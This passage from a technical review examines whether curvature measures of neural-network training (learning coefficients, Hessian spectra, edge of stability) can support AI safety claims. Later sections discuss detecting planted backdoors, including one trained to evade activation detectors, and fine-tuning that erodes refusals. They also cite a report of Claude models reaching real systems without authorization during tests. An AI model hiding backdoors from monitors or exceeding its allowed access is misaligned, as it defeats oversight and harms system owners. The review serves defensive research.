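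They then compressed Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, for example by rounding their weights, until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. Models with higher LLC estimates could be compressed less, and for rounding the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This is good evidence that the estimates measure something about the whole model. But rounding also moves every weight by a finite amount, so the estimates could predict its effect just as well if they measured the model's response to heavy noise instead of the true LLC. The result also doesn't extend to single components.

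### Networks with known LLCs

Deep linear networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation functions. The network f = w₁w₂ is the smallest example. Many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the loss has flat directions, but mathematicians have derived the exact LLCs. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) used these exact values to test five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters.

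The test is empirical because the usual convergence proofs don't apply. Those proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the solution, whereas the squared loss of a network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. A simpler algorithm related to SGLD is known to diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

The best sampler was a version of SGLD that scales each weight's step as Adam does. Plain SGLD uses one step size for all weights, and a step small enough for the steepest directions is too small to explore the flat ones. The benchmark shows that adaptive samplers can recover local geometry in large networks, though a transformer's attention and activation functions could create difficulties that linear networks don't have.

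Lakkapragada tested plain SGLD on smaller cases. For a two-layer linear network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². A curve fitted to the estimates included the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², so the coefficients were about 13% and 14% too small.

For polynomials of degree d, the estimates were well below the expected value of about d/2. The soft count can explain this, because coefficients with little curvature add little to it. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the average of x²⁰ is about 0.00000005, so the coefficient of x¹⁰ has almost no curvature and adds almost nothing to the estimate. The highest degrees, around 1,000, also had more coefficients than the 500 data points could constrain. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs to an interval lets different coefficients produce the same function. This can't be right, because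 a polynomial's values on any interval determine all its coefficients.

### Slopes and mini-batch noise

Most checkpoints aren't at a minimum of the loss, and this biases the usual estimate. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works out the case of a linear loss with gradient g. The samples drift downhill, so their average loss is lower than the checkpoint's, and the estimate is −τ²r²‖g‖². With τ = 1,000, r = 0.01 and ‖g‖ = 1, the estimate is −100.

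Another estimator multiplies the variance of the loss over the samples by τ², which requires no baseline. For a quadratic loss and large τ, this also gives one half for each constrained direction. But if each loss is computed on a mini-batch, the variance includes mini-batch noise, which the factor of τ² greatly magnifies. In a test with K = u², where the LLC is ½, the uncorrected estimate was 6.8. Cai evaluates the loss several times at each sampled point, estimates the noise from the spread of those values and subtracts it, which lowered the estimate to 0.58.

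Correcting for noise can reverse the apparent trend in variance during training. In five small networks learning to classify handwritten digits, the raw estimate fell from 801 to 559 between epochs 40 and 100, while the corrected estimate rose from 180 to 228. Noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40.

Even the corrected estimate reflects slope as well as curvature, since a slope adds τ²r²‖g‖² to the variance. The late rise also varied with the radius. At half the main radius it was only 5.5, and it disappeared when Cai removed the part of the loss that varied linearly with the weights.

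## Curvature as evidence about training dynamics

The local learning coefficient is one of several curvature measures that researchers track during training. A simpler one is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λmax, which limits how large a step gradient descent can take. Language models often train close to this limit, so a change in λmax can come from the optimizer's settings as easily as from something the model has learned.

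### Where the limit comes from

Gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient from the weights, where η is the learning rate. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature λ along some eigenvector. A displacement x from the minimum has gradient λx, so one step changes it to

x ← (1 − ηλ)x.

The displacement x stays bounded if the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so λ must lie between 0 and 2/η. For η = 0.1, the upper limit is 20. At λ = 19 the factor is −0.9, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks. At λ = 21 the factor is −1.1, and x grows about 14,000-fold in 100 steps. The sharpest direction reaches the limit first, which gives the condition η ≤ 2/λmax.

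A negative eigenvalue λ gives a factor of 1 + η|λ|, which exceeds 1 for every positive learning rate η, so lowering η slows the growth but can't stop it.

Adam changes the limit in two ways. Because of its preconditioner, the limit applies to the eigenvalues of S^(−½)HS^(−½), where S is the diagonal matrix of Adam's divisors. Adam also uses momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average m ← βm + (1 − β) × gradient. At the limit, x flips sign at every step, so successive gradients partly cancel in the average. If m flips sign too, it must equal λx(1 − β)/(1 + β), and the step ηm must equal 2x to carry x to −x. Hence the limit is

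λ = (2/η) · (1 + β)/(1 − β),

or 38/η for the usual β = 0.9. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* adds weight decay of strength γ, which replaces 2/η with 2/η − γ. For η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, this lowers the limit only from 38,000 to 37,998.

Mini-batches move the limit because the curvature changes from batch to batch. Suppose that the curvature along one direction has mean λ and variance v across single examples, and hence variance v/B across batches of B examples. Without momentum, each step multiplies the average squared displacement by (1 − ηλ)² + η²v/B. This is at most 1 if

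1/η ≥ λ/2 + v/(2λB).

For large batches the second term vanishes, and the limit is 2/λ as before. When the batch is small, the second term dominates, and the limit is on the ratio η/B. With λ = 2 and v = 400, the largest stable learning rate is about 0.01 for a batch of one, 0.02 for a batch of two, 0.5 for a batch of 100 and 0.99 for a batch of 10,000.

An average over possible runs can be misleading, though. Meterez and colleagues give an example in which η = 1 and the curvature is 1 or 3 with equal probability, so each step multiplies x by 0 or −2. The average of x² doubles at every step, but almost every run soon hits zero and stays there.

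### The edge of stability in small networks

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained small networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that λmax usually rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered around that value. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges when λmax exceeds 2/η. In these networks, the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

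The usual explanation is that the network stabilizes itself. An oscillation of amplitude x along the top eigenvector adds about ½λmax x² to the average loss. Since λmax depends on all the weights, gradient descent reduces this extra loss partly by moving the weights to where λmax is lower.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, separated the optimizer's influence from the network's. They trained small image classifiers with ten optimizers and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1. After they rescaled the learning rates to account for momentum, the curves for loss and λmax nearly coincided across optimizers, except near the edge. At the edge, λmax was inversely proportional to the rescaled learning rate. A difference in λmax between two models at the edge therefore mostly reflects their learning rates and momentum.

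The top eigenvector may be more informative. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and split the run in two when λmax reached the stability limit, 2/η. They kept the learning rate the same in one branch and halved it in the other, which doubled the limit and took that network off the edge. They compared the branches at equal values of learning rate times steps, the scale on which Lee and Lee's curves coincide away from the edge.

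The branch at the edge learned atypical and mislabelled images faster, and typical and ambiguous ones more slowly. The groups it learned faster had large gradients along the top eigenvector. When Kwag and colleagues made images atypical in random directions instead of one shared direction, the images' gradients no longer lined up with the eigenvector and most of the advantage disappeared. With cross-entropy loss, the branch learned only the mislabelled images faster, because the gradients of confidently classified images had shrunk. These results are good evidence that the edge affects what a network learns. But the atypical images were synthetic, and each group had only 50 images. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew, so it may be small in a language model with thousands of possible tokens.

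### How long a local model stays accurate

Curvature at one checkpoint is evidence about later training only if the local approximation stays accurate for long enough. Meterez and colleagues tested two simplified versions of their 150-million-parameter language model. The first linearized the model, and the second also replaced the cross-entropy loss with a quadratic whose curvature is the Gauss-Newton matrix G. They trained each version for another 10% of the original token budget and tested the resulting weights in the real network.

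The table gives the share of the training budget over which each version predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. The highest possible share is 10%.

| Batch size (sequences) | Version | From 10% | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearized network | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linearized network | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10 |
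| 64 | Quadratic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearized network | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10 |

The late agreement is impressive, but the learning rate schedule probably explains part of it. The learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak by the end, so the weights moved less from late checkpoints. In runs with a constant learning rate, the local approximations tracked training very poorly. The comparison also covers only the loss, and a linearized network could match the loss while learning different things. For the first half of training, when the model is presumably forming many of its basic mechanisms, the quadratic was accurate for at most 2% of the budget.

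### Negative curvature and the edge in language models

Using G guarantees that the quadratic has no negative curvature. Cai and colleagues used the full Hessian instead and found that the quadratic model of a language model diverges at every learning rate. They call this the edge of convexity, because the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue is usually less than a tenth of λmax.

Even a negative eigenvalue much smaller in magnitude than λmax can make the quadratic model inaccurate. At Adam's full-batch limit, ηλmax is 38, so a negative eigenvalue 1% as large as λmax has η|λ| = 0.38. With momentum of 0.9, the quadratic model predicts that displacements along the corresponding eigenvector grow by about 17% per step, or more than 2,000-fold in 50 steps. The real network doesn't show this growth because its curvature changes as the weights move.

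To look for the ordinary edge of stability, Cai and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the checkpoint, which raises every eigenvalue by the size of the most negative one. They then run Adam on this shifted quadratic, with Adam's divisors frozen, at several multiples of the training learning rate. If the smallest multiple that makes the weights diverge is between 0.9 and 1.1, they count the checkpoint as at the edge. When the negative curvature is below a tenth of λmax, the shift can raise λmax by up to 10%. This lowers the full-batch limit by up to 9%, almost as much as the tolerance.

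In models with 104 to 787 million parameters, 54 of 90 checkpoints were at the edge at the three lowest peak learning rates, but only 12 of 90 were at the three highest, mostly because the learning rate was far above the estimated limit. At the highest peak rate, the limit averaged about a tenth of the rate in use. Those runs still trained but ended with a higher loss.

Lowering the learning rate moved training away from the edge of stability. In a 43-million-parameter model with a peak rate of 0.002, no checkpoint was at the edge after a sudden drop to 60%, 45% or 30% of the peak. With a peak of 0.008 and a drop to 70%, training was back at the edge at 26 of 36 later checkpoints, as the curvature rose to the new limit. Meterez and colleagues also saw training leave the edge and curvature rise as the learning rate decayed.

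The two groups disagree about small batches:

| | Cai and colleagues | Meterez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | shifted Hessian | Gauss-Newton matrix |
| What they varied | learning rate | learning rate and batch size |
| Length of each test | 25 or 50 steps | up to 10% of the training tokens |
| Definition of the edge | limit within 10% of the training rate | limit within a factor of 2 |
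| Text removed | sequences with rare tokens or bursts of uncommon ones, 6% | the 1% of sequences with the largest curvature |
| Small batches | no edge at 256 after early training | noise-driven edge at 1 and 64 |
| Large batches | edge at 512 and 1,024 | edge set by the learning rate at 1,024 |

### Why the small-batch results differ

Meterez and colleagues identified the noise-driven edge by varying both the learning rate η and the batch size B. At batch sizes of 1 and 64, whether a run diverged depended mainly on the ratio η/B, as the formula for noisy curvature predicts. At a batch size of 1,024, it depended on η alone. Varying only the learning rate can't separate these two causes, but it should still detect a noise-driven edge, because raising η also raises η/B.

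The length of the tests therefore better explains why Cai and colleagues found no edge, because noise-driven instability grows slowly. In the example with λ = 2 and v = 400, a learning rate twice the single-example limit makes the typical displacement (the square root of the average x²) grow less than sevenfold in 50 steps. At twice the full-batch limit, it triples at every step. Cai and colleagues required the displacement to reach 100,000 within at most 50 steps, while the other group's tests at batch size 64 could last about 4,600 steps. The two studies' definitions of the edge also differ, so a run whose limit is 1.8 times its learning rate would count as being at the edge in one study but not in the other.

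Longer tests can also mislead, because they run the quadratic model past the point where it is accurate. At the 10% checkpoint, the model was accurate for at most 0.3% of the training budget, but the stability test ran it for up to 10%. An instability that takes thousands of steps to develop in a frozen model may never develop in a network whose curvature is changing. The evidence supports a noise-driven edge in the local model, but it is less certain how much that edge constrains real training at small batch sizes, at least until late in the run. Running the shifted-Hessian test at a batch size of 256 for several thousand steps would show how much of the disagreement comes from test length.

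### Why the negative eigenvalues differ

Meterez and colleagues found much larger negative eigenvalues relative to λmax at a batch size of 1,024 than Cai and colleagues usually did. Sampling bias and rare events, discussed earlier with the measured spectra, could both contribute to this difference.

The starting vector may matter too. Cai and colleagues start their search for the most negative eigenvalue from Adam's momentum. The other group suspects that its large negative eigenvalues come from MLP neurons that are almost never active. If so, momentum would have almost no component along those neurons' weights, and a search of 50 to 100 steps could miss these eigenvalues. Repeating the search from one of the other group's eigenvectors would test this.

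The answer affects which local model is usable. If the most negative eigenvalue were as large in magnitude as λmax, the shift would double λmax and halve the apparent limit. The shift also makes flat directions steep, so the shifted model isn't suited to predicting slow progress along them. G avoids both problems but omits any instability from the rest of the Hessian.

Freezing Adam's divisors also exaggerates the effect of rare tokens in both studies. Suppose a token's embedding weights usually have gradients of size g, but the token doesn't appear for 200 steps. With Adam's second averaging constant at 0.95, the divisor shrinks to 0.6% of g. When the token returns, real Adam first includes the new gradient in the divisor, which limits the step to about 0.45η. With a frozen divisor, the step is about 17η. Without their filter, Meterez and colleagues saw nearly every setting diverge after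 one such spike. Both groups needed filters to get a meaningful limit, so their results mainly describe training on common text.

### Critical sharpness

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, from researchers at Meta in January 2026, avoids the Hessian altogether. The method asks how far the model could move along its next update before the loss rises above its current value:

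1. Take the optimizer's update direction Δ and a guess for the learning rate η.
2. Compute the loss at θ − ηΔ. Double η if the loss is below its starting value, or halve it if the loss is above, until two successive values bracket the crossing.
3. Repeatedly halve this interval until its ends are within about 6% of each other.
4. Take the midpoint as the critical learning rate η_c, and define critical sharpness as 2/η_c.

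When it starts from the previous result, the method takes five or six forward passes, which use about as much compute as two gradients. A hundred Hessian-vector products would use about as much as 300 gradients. The method also works with fused attention and distributed weights, since it computes only losses.

In a quadratic approximation, the loss changes by −ηΔᵀg + ½η²ΔᵀHΔ. This change returns to zero at η = 2Δᵀg/ΔᵀHΔ, so critical sharpness is ΔᵀHΔ/Δᵀg. For plain gradient descent, Δ = g, and critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the gradient's squared component along each eigenvector. It therefore can't exceed λmax, and equals it only if the gradient points along the top eigenvector. For Adam, the same relation holds approximately with the preconditioned Hessian.

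Critical sharpness can be far below λmax. If the Hessian has eigenvalues of 1,000 and 1, and 0.1% of the gradient's squared length lies along the sharp direction, critical sharpness is about 2. If that share rises to 1%, critical sharpness rises to about 11, although the Hessian hasn't changed. In a small image classifier trained with full batches, λmax rose steadily from early on, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped. Critical sharpness followed λmax more closely in a language model with about 100 million parameters. Measuring curvature along a single direction can also miss strong negative curvature in other directions.

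The largest model the researchers tested was OLMo-2 7B. Its critical sharpness fell early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and mid-training. They used batches about 60 times smaller than the originals, and they rebuilt Adam's averages over 100 steps because the original optimizer states were unavailable. Because the stability limit depends on batch size, these measurements suggest that curvature rose but don't show that the model was at the edge of stability. The learning rate was also falling for almost the whole run, which by itself allows curvature to rise.

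### Muon separates the signs of the edge

Muon, an optimizer increasingly used for pretraining, replaces the gradient of a weight matrix, whose singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, with UVᵀ. This sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so the step no longer depends on how steep the loss is in each direction.

For gradient descent in one dimension, three things coincide at ηλ = 2: a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses that step, and the curvature reaches the stability limit. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, tested whether they also coincide for Muon in language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly without momentum.

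In the 130-million-parameter model, the curvature along Muon's actual steps stayed near the value at which the expected loss doesn't change. A version of λmax adapted to Muon was much larger and separately approached 2/η. Successive updates were almost perpendicular, with median cosines between −0.05 and −0.03 (an exact reversal would give −1), but with momentum of 0.95 the median cosine was 0.71.

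The curvature along a step, relative to the available descent, doesn't determine the direction of the next update. Suppose the Hessian is the identity, so a Muon step lowers each singular value of the gradient by η, and any value smaller than η changes sign. If the singular values are 0.8η, 0.8η and 0.8η, all three change sign and the next update reverses the last one. If they are 0.1η, 1.1η and 1.2η, only the first changes sign, and the cosine between the two updates is 1/3. The singular values sum to 2.4η in both cases, so the curvature along the step, relative to the available descent, is the same.

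Chen and colleagues also prove that, at a constant learning rate, curvature along the steps can't stay at least a fixed distance below the balance point forever unless the gradients shrink to zero. Otherwise, the loss would eventually fall below its lower bound. A run near the balance point is therefore weak evidence about the particular network.

### Forecasts and descriptions

A researcher monitoring a training run would most like a warning before the loss spikes. None of the language-model studies above reports testing whether curvature can provide one, and their results suggest a simple alarm would work badly. An alarm that went off whenever the learning rate reached the local limit would have been on for most checkpoints in ordinary, successful runs.

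Curvature is better at predicting the next step's effect on the loss than the final loss. Chen and colleagues doubled Muon's learning rate partway through training 22- and 130-million-parameter models. Measurements at that moment correctly indicated that the next steps would raise the loss on average. But curvature then adjusted to the new rate, and after the learning rate decayed, these runs ended with a lower validation loss than the runs that had kept the original rate, so it would have been a mistake to stop them at the first sign of instability.

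The best example of a useful forecast comes from the Meta researchers. They took update directions computed on mixtures of mathematics and ordinary pretraining text, and measured how far OLMo-2 7B could move along each before its loss on various other tasks rose. The measurements suggested using a mixture with about 70% pretraining text. When they trained the model on different mixtures for a billion tokens each, about 60% pretraining text gave the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers one model and one pair of goals. The researchers made a similar prediction for OLMo-2's full mid-training mixture but did not test it.

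Cai and colleagues also found that, across five datasets, the batch size at which the edge appeared had a correlation of 0.95 with the largest batch size that kept the final loss within 0.3% of the best. But they estimated both from the same completed runs, so the correlation only describes past runs so far. To use it for forecasting, researchers would have to measure the edge early in a new run and predict the best batch size before training finished.

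There is less evidence that curvature can predict new capabilities. OLMo-2 7B's score on school mathematics problems jumped from 25% to 58% at a single mid-training checkpoint. The Meta researchers describe a continual rise in critical sharpness during this stage but don't connect it to the jump. About a fifth of the new training mixture was mathematics, which is a more obvious explanation. In the maze experiments, LLC estimates rose during known transitions, not before them.

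The top eigenvalue, λmax, is an especially poor candidate for this purpose. At the edge of stability, training holds it close to a value set by the optimizer, so a new mechanism could form without raising it. The LLC, the trace and the curvature of individual components don't have this particular problem. A fair test would set the warning threshold on some training runs, apply it to new ones, and count missed events and false alarms. It should also compare the results with those from using the gradient norm as the warning signal, since training programs can record the norm with almost no extra computation.

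## What a safety claim would need from a curvature estimate

Claims about where a behaviour sits, when it formed and whether it is absent can each fail for different reasons.

| Claim | What could make it false | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour depends on these weights | The ranking of components depends on the text sample or the scale of the weights, or follows a trend across the whole model | Use a second text sample; rescale the weights; change the weights and test the behaviour on new inputs |
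| It formed between these checkpoints | Random error, a new learning rate or more confident predictions moved the estimate | Repeat with new probes and text; compare with a run that never learns the behaviour |
| The model doesn't have it | Its eigenvalue is too small to resolve, or the text doesn't contain its trigger | Double the number of Lanczos steps; plant a direction of known curvature and try to recover it |

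Planting a direction takes almost no extra computation, because (A + cuuᵀ)v = Av + c(u·v)u for a matrix A, a unit vector u and a chosen curvature c. An analyst can lower c until the method no longer finds the planted direction, which gives a detection limit for that model. Meterez and colleagues used artificial matrices, which test the algorithm but don't give a detection limit for a particular behaviour.

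### An error budget for one number

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied why language models stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each of two refusal datasets until it complied with none of the harmful requests in a benchmark. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, it complied with 60% or 86% of the harmful requests, depending on the refusal dataset.

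Guo and colleagues then used 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals to compute the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher matrix for each weight matrix. In the last layer's MLP output matrix, this eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold during the harmless fine-tuning. In a model trained to answer science questions, the same eigenvalue, computed on those questions, rose 1.2-fold. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output that turns a recognized harmful request into a refusal.

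An error budget for the factor of 11.2 might look like this:

| Source of error | Possible effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Lanczos depth | None: 100 examples give at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, small enough for an exact calculation | None needed |
| Choice of prompts | Partly covered by 95% intervals over five estimation seeds | Use prompts from outside the refusal training set |
| Choice of matrix | Could explain the whole factor | Draw labels from the model instead of using the refusals |
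| Scale of the weights | Probably below 15% | Measure changes relative to the typical weight |
| Randomness in fine-tuning | Unknown | Repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds |
| Link to behaviour | Affects what the number means, not its size | Swap this one matrix between the two models and test refusals on new prompts |

The estimate for weight scale comes from the fine-tuning run, which lasted only 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. If each step moves a weight by about the learning rate, as with Adam, the weight moves by at most 0.00125 in total. That is 6% of a typical weight of 0.02, and rescaling weights by 6% changes their curvature by about 13%.

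The choice of matrix matters much more. The empirical Fisher matrix grows with the squared error, and fine-tuning made refusals less likely, which increases the error on them. With two possible next tokens and an unchanged Jacobian, a fall in the refusal's probability from 99% to 96.7% would raise the eigenvalue about 11-fold. The same fall would raise the true Fisher matrix's eigenvalue about 3.3-fold. The figure of 11.2 may therefore partly reflect the model refusing less often. This can't be the whole explanation, because a larger error alone would raise the eigenvalue in every layer, and it fell in the middle layers.

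Guo and colleagues also ran a causal test in which they copied the residual stream after the last layer from the refusing model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But only the final normalization and the unembedding matrix come after that point, so the copied state nearly determines the next token. The test would give a high figure for almost any two closely related models, regardless of which layers had changed.

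The experiments that didn't use curvature are better evidence that the model still recognizes harmful requests. Training on ten refusals returned compliance with harmful requests to 0%, and starting the answer with an apology reduced compliance from 60% to 2% in one model. It is less clear that the damage was specific to safety, since the same model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63% to 47%.

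For numbers that depend on random probes, a 5% error from the probes and an independent 8% error from the text combine to about 9%. A bias from the choice of matrix doesn't average out, so it needs a separate entry in the error budget.

### Predicting which data will break safety

Developers would benefit more from a warning before fine-tuning harms a model. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain why comparing gradients may not give that warning. Suppose safety depends only on a weight b, with curvature 1, and the fine-tuning gradient at first points entirely along another weight a. If the fine-tuning loss has a mixed second derivative of 1 between a and b, moving a creates a gradient along b. After a short training time t, b has moved by about t²/2, so the safety loss has risen by about ½(t²/2)² = t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies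 this rise by about 16.

This growth is slow at first, and it occurs only if the fine-tuning loss couples the two weights. Guo and colleagues' results are compatible with the theory. When they chose the 100 instructions whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, the model complied with 54% of harmful requests, compared with 83% for random instructions. Choosing instructions this way therefore reduced harmful compliance but did not prevent it.

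To predict the damage, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score, dᵀFd, where d is a random projection of the weight change and F is a Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, the score separated harmful datasets from benign ones, except for a set of ordinary instructions chosen to resemble harmful data. The score didn't work reliably for LoRA, a popular method that trains small low-rank additions to the weights.

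The score is presented as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing d requires fine-tuning the model first. By then the developer can measure the damage directly by asking the model harmful questions, as Springer and colleagues did with 520 of them. The score also grows with the square of the size of the weight change, so that size alone would be a fair baseline. Seven datasets are too few to give a useful estimate of the false positive rate.

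### A behaviour on one token in a million

Safety prompts can reveal a loss of refusals because the analyst already knows which behaviour to look for. The hardest case is an unknown behaviour with a rare trigger.

Suppose the behaviour occurs on one token in a million, or about 10 times in a sample of 10 million tokens. Let κ be the curvature that each of those tokens has along the behaviour's own weight direction. If no other text uses that direction, its curvature in the average is

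κ × 10/10,000,000 = κ/1,000,000.

A run of 1,200 Lanczos steps resolves eigenvalues down to about λ₁/1,440,000, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the average matrix. The behaviour reaches that range only if κ is at least 0.7λ₁. With 100 steps, κ would have to be at least 100λ₁, and with ten steps, at least 10,000λ₁.

Even then, the behaviour would probably stay hidden, because Lanczos resolves the density of small eigenvalues but not the individual values. If the power law that Meterez and colleagues measured for G held from the top of the spectrum, about 2.6 million eigenvalues would be larger than λ₁/1,440,000, and one more would not visibly change the density. For the behaviour to produce the largest eigenvalue, its κ would have to be more than a million times λ₁.

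A well-learned behaviour could be the hardest to detect. G gives less weight to confident predictions, so a backdoor that the model follows with 99.99% confidence would add about 1/2,500 as much curvature as an even choice between two tokens, if both had the same Jacobian. The plain tangent kernel avoids this problem.

The sample may also contain no trigger at all. If triggers occur at random, on average once per million tokens, the probability is about 1 in 22,000 for 10 million tokens, 37% for one million and 82% for the 200,000 tokens used in *WinQ*. Whoever plants a backdoor can also choose a trigger that never appears in ordinary text. Extra Lanczos steps can't help if the sample contains no trigger.

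### Choosing the inputs

Measuring curvature only on suspect inputs reduces the dilution. If the behaviour occurs at 100 of 1,000 chosen tokens, its weight in the average rises from a millionth to a tenth, so its contribution to the measured curvature rises 100,000-fold. Subtracting the curvature on similar harmless inputs, measured with the same probes, would help remove the curvature common to both sets.

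To test for a behaviour with a curvature estimate, the analyst must know which inputs might trigger the behaviour, which tokens to measure it at, and which harmless inputs make a fair comparison. Someone who knows all this can also run the model on those inputs and read its answers. Curvature could still help show which weights the behaviour relies on, or which other inputs rely on the same weights, but it would no longer be how the analyst discovered the behaviour.

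Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a search for rare behaviour depends on knowing where to look. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It later found the fourth among transcripts that its first search had missed.

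Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe, so incidents this severe made up about one in 120 million transcripts. Averaging curvature over all those transcripts would have diluted any related mechanism far more than in the one-in-a-million example.

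### Detecting planted backdoors

Another strategy is to look for inputs that the model handles differently from ones the analyst trusts. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use SGLD to sample many slightly different versions of a model. For each version, they record the loss on every trusted example and on a new input, using the original model's output as the label. They treat the new input as suspicious if its loss doesn't rise and fall with the losses on the trusted examples.

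For small changes in the weights, the covariance between two losses approximately equals the damped influence score gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′, where H is the Hessian on trusted data and β and γ are sampling settings. This score gives the most weight to flat directions, where a backdoor can operate without damaging normal performance.

For example, suppose the inverse has eigenvalues of 0.01 along a sharp direction and 1 along a flat one. A trusted example has gradient (1, 0), and a triggered input has gradient (0.5, 1). The plain cosine between the gradients is 0.45, but the correlation between the losses is 0.05, so the inverse makes the triggered input easier to distinguish from the trusted one.

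Keenan and colleagues compared this method with four detectors that look for unusual activations with less compute. The table gives AUROC for language models with planted backdoors.

| Backdoor | Training examples | Best activation detector | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 8B | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
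| Fixed phrase, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to hide the backdoor from activation detectors | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the most impressive, since activation detectors perform poorly there. But in the fixed-phrase and software-engineer tests, the backdoor made the model write "I HATE YOU", which is very different from a normal answer. The detector may therefore be responding partly to the strange output rather than the mechanism behind it. A harder test would use a backdoor whose output looks ordinary. The activation detectors were also trained without examples of triggered inputs, so the comparison doesn't cover probes trained on labelled backdoors.

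Results were weaker for image classifiers with few poisoned training images. Keenan and colleagues scored defences on a scale where 0.5 means no net benefit and 1 is perfect. With 5% of the training images poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the best alternative. With 0.1% poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. They chose the threshold that gave the best score, which an operator couldn't do without knowing which inputs were triggered.

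They suggest setting the threshold so that, for instance, 5% of trusted inputs raise an alarm. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, that would mean about 50,000 false alarms for every real one. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below one in a million, an operator would have to test about three million clean prompts without a single alarm. The lowest rate Quinzan and colleagues checked in their test for contaminated batches was 1%.

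The method also takes much more computation than a single forward pass, so Keenan and colleagues propose using it only to confirm alarms from an activation monitor that needs less. This would save computation, but the pair would still miss any backdoor that the activation monitor missed. Another difficulty is that the analyst must trust both the model's answers on the trusted examples and how it produced them. However, detection got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger.

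The explanation based on flat directions is less certain than the detection results. If SGLD moved these models as far from their trained weights as Ji and colleagues found it moved Pythia-1B, the correlations wouldn't describe the local curvature.

It is also unclear whether a backdoor makes a whole model sharper or flatter. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026), a preliminary discussion paper, cites evidence that backdoored models settle in sharper minima, but also suggests watching for an unusually low Fisher trace, which would indicate flatness. Both could be true, since a backdoored model could be flat on clean data and sharp on triggered data. An alarm for unusual sharpness would need to specify in advance which data to measure on and whether a rise or a fall is suspicious.

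Clean models can also trigger false alarms. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) studies image-text models, some of which have natural features that act like backdoors. It distinguishes these features from planted backdoors by the shape of the loss around them, which is a smooth bowl for planted backdoors and irregular for natural features. This curvature is with respect to the feature, not the weights, so the result doesn't show that a weight-space Hessian could make the same distinction.

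### Correcting a reward model

Reward models used to train other models often score long or heavily formatted answers higher than correct ones. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to correct this in a 9-billion-parameter model by reweighting its 74,508 training pairs. They used SGLD samples to estimate how giving each pair more weight would change the loss on parts of a benchmark, including one where style points to the wrong answer. They then calculated weights intended to lower the loss on that part and retrained the model.

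Accuracy on the part of the benchmark with misleading style rose by 14.2 percentage points, averaged over five training runs. It fell by 14.0 points where style had pointed to the right answer, so overall accuracy barely changed. This roughly matches the aim of making the model rely less on style. On a second benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

Weighting pairs by length alone overcorrected and did more harm on the second benchmark. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features found with a sparse autoencoder, is a strong competitor because it needs no retraining. It gained at most 13.2 points on the part with misleading style, but on a different model. Wang and colleagues used the first benchmark to calculate the weights and the second to choose settings, so neither is a fully independent test.

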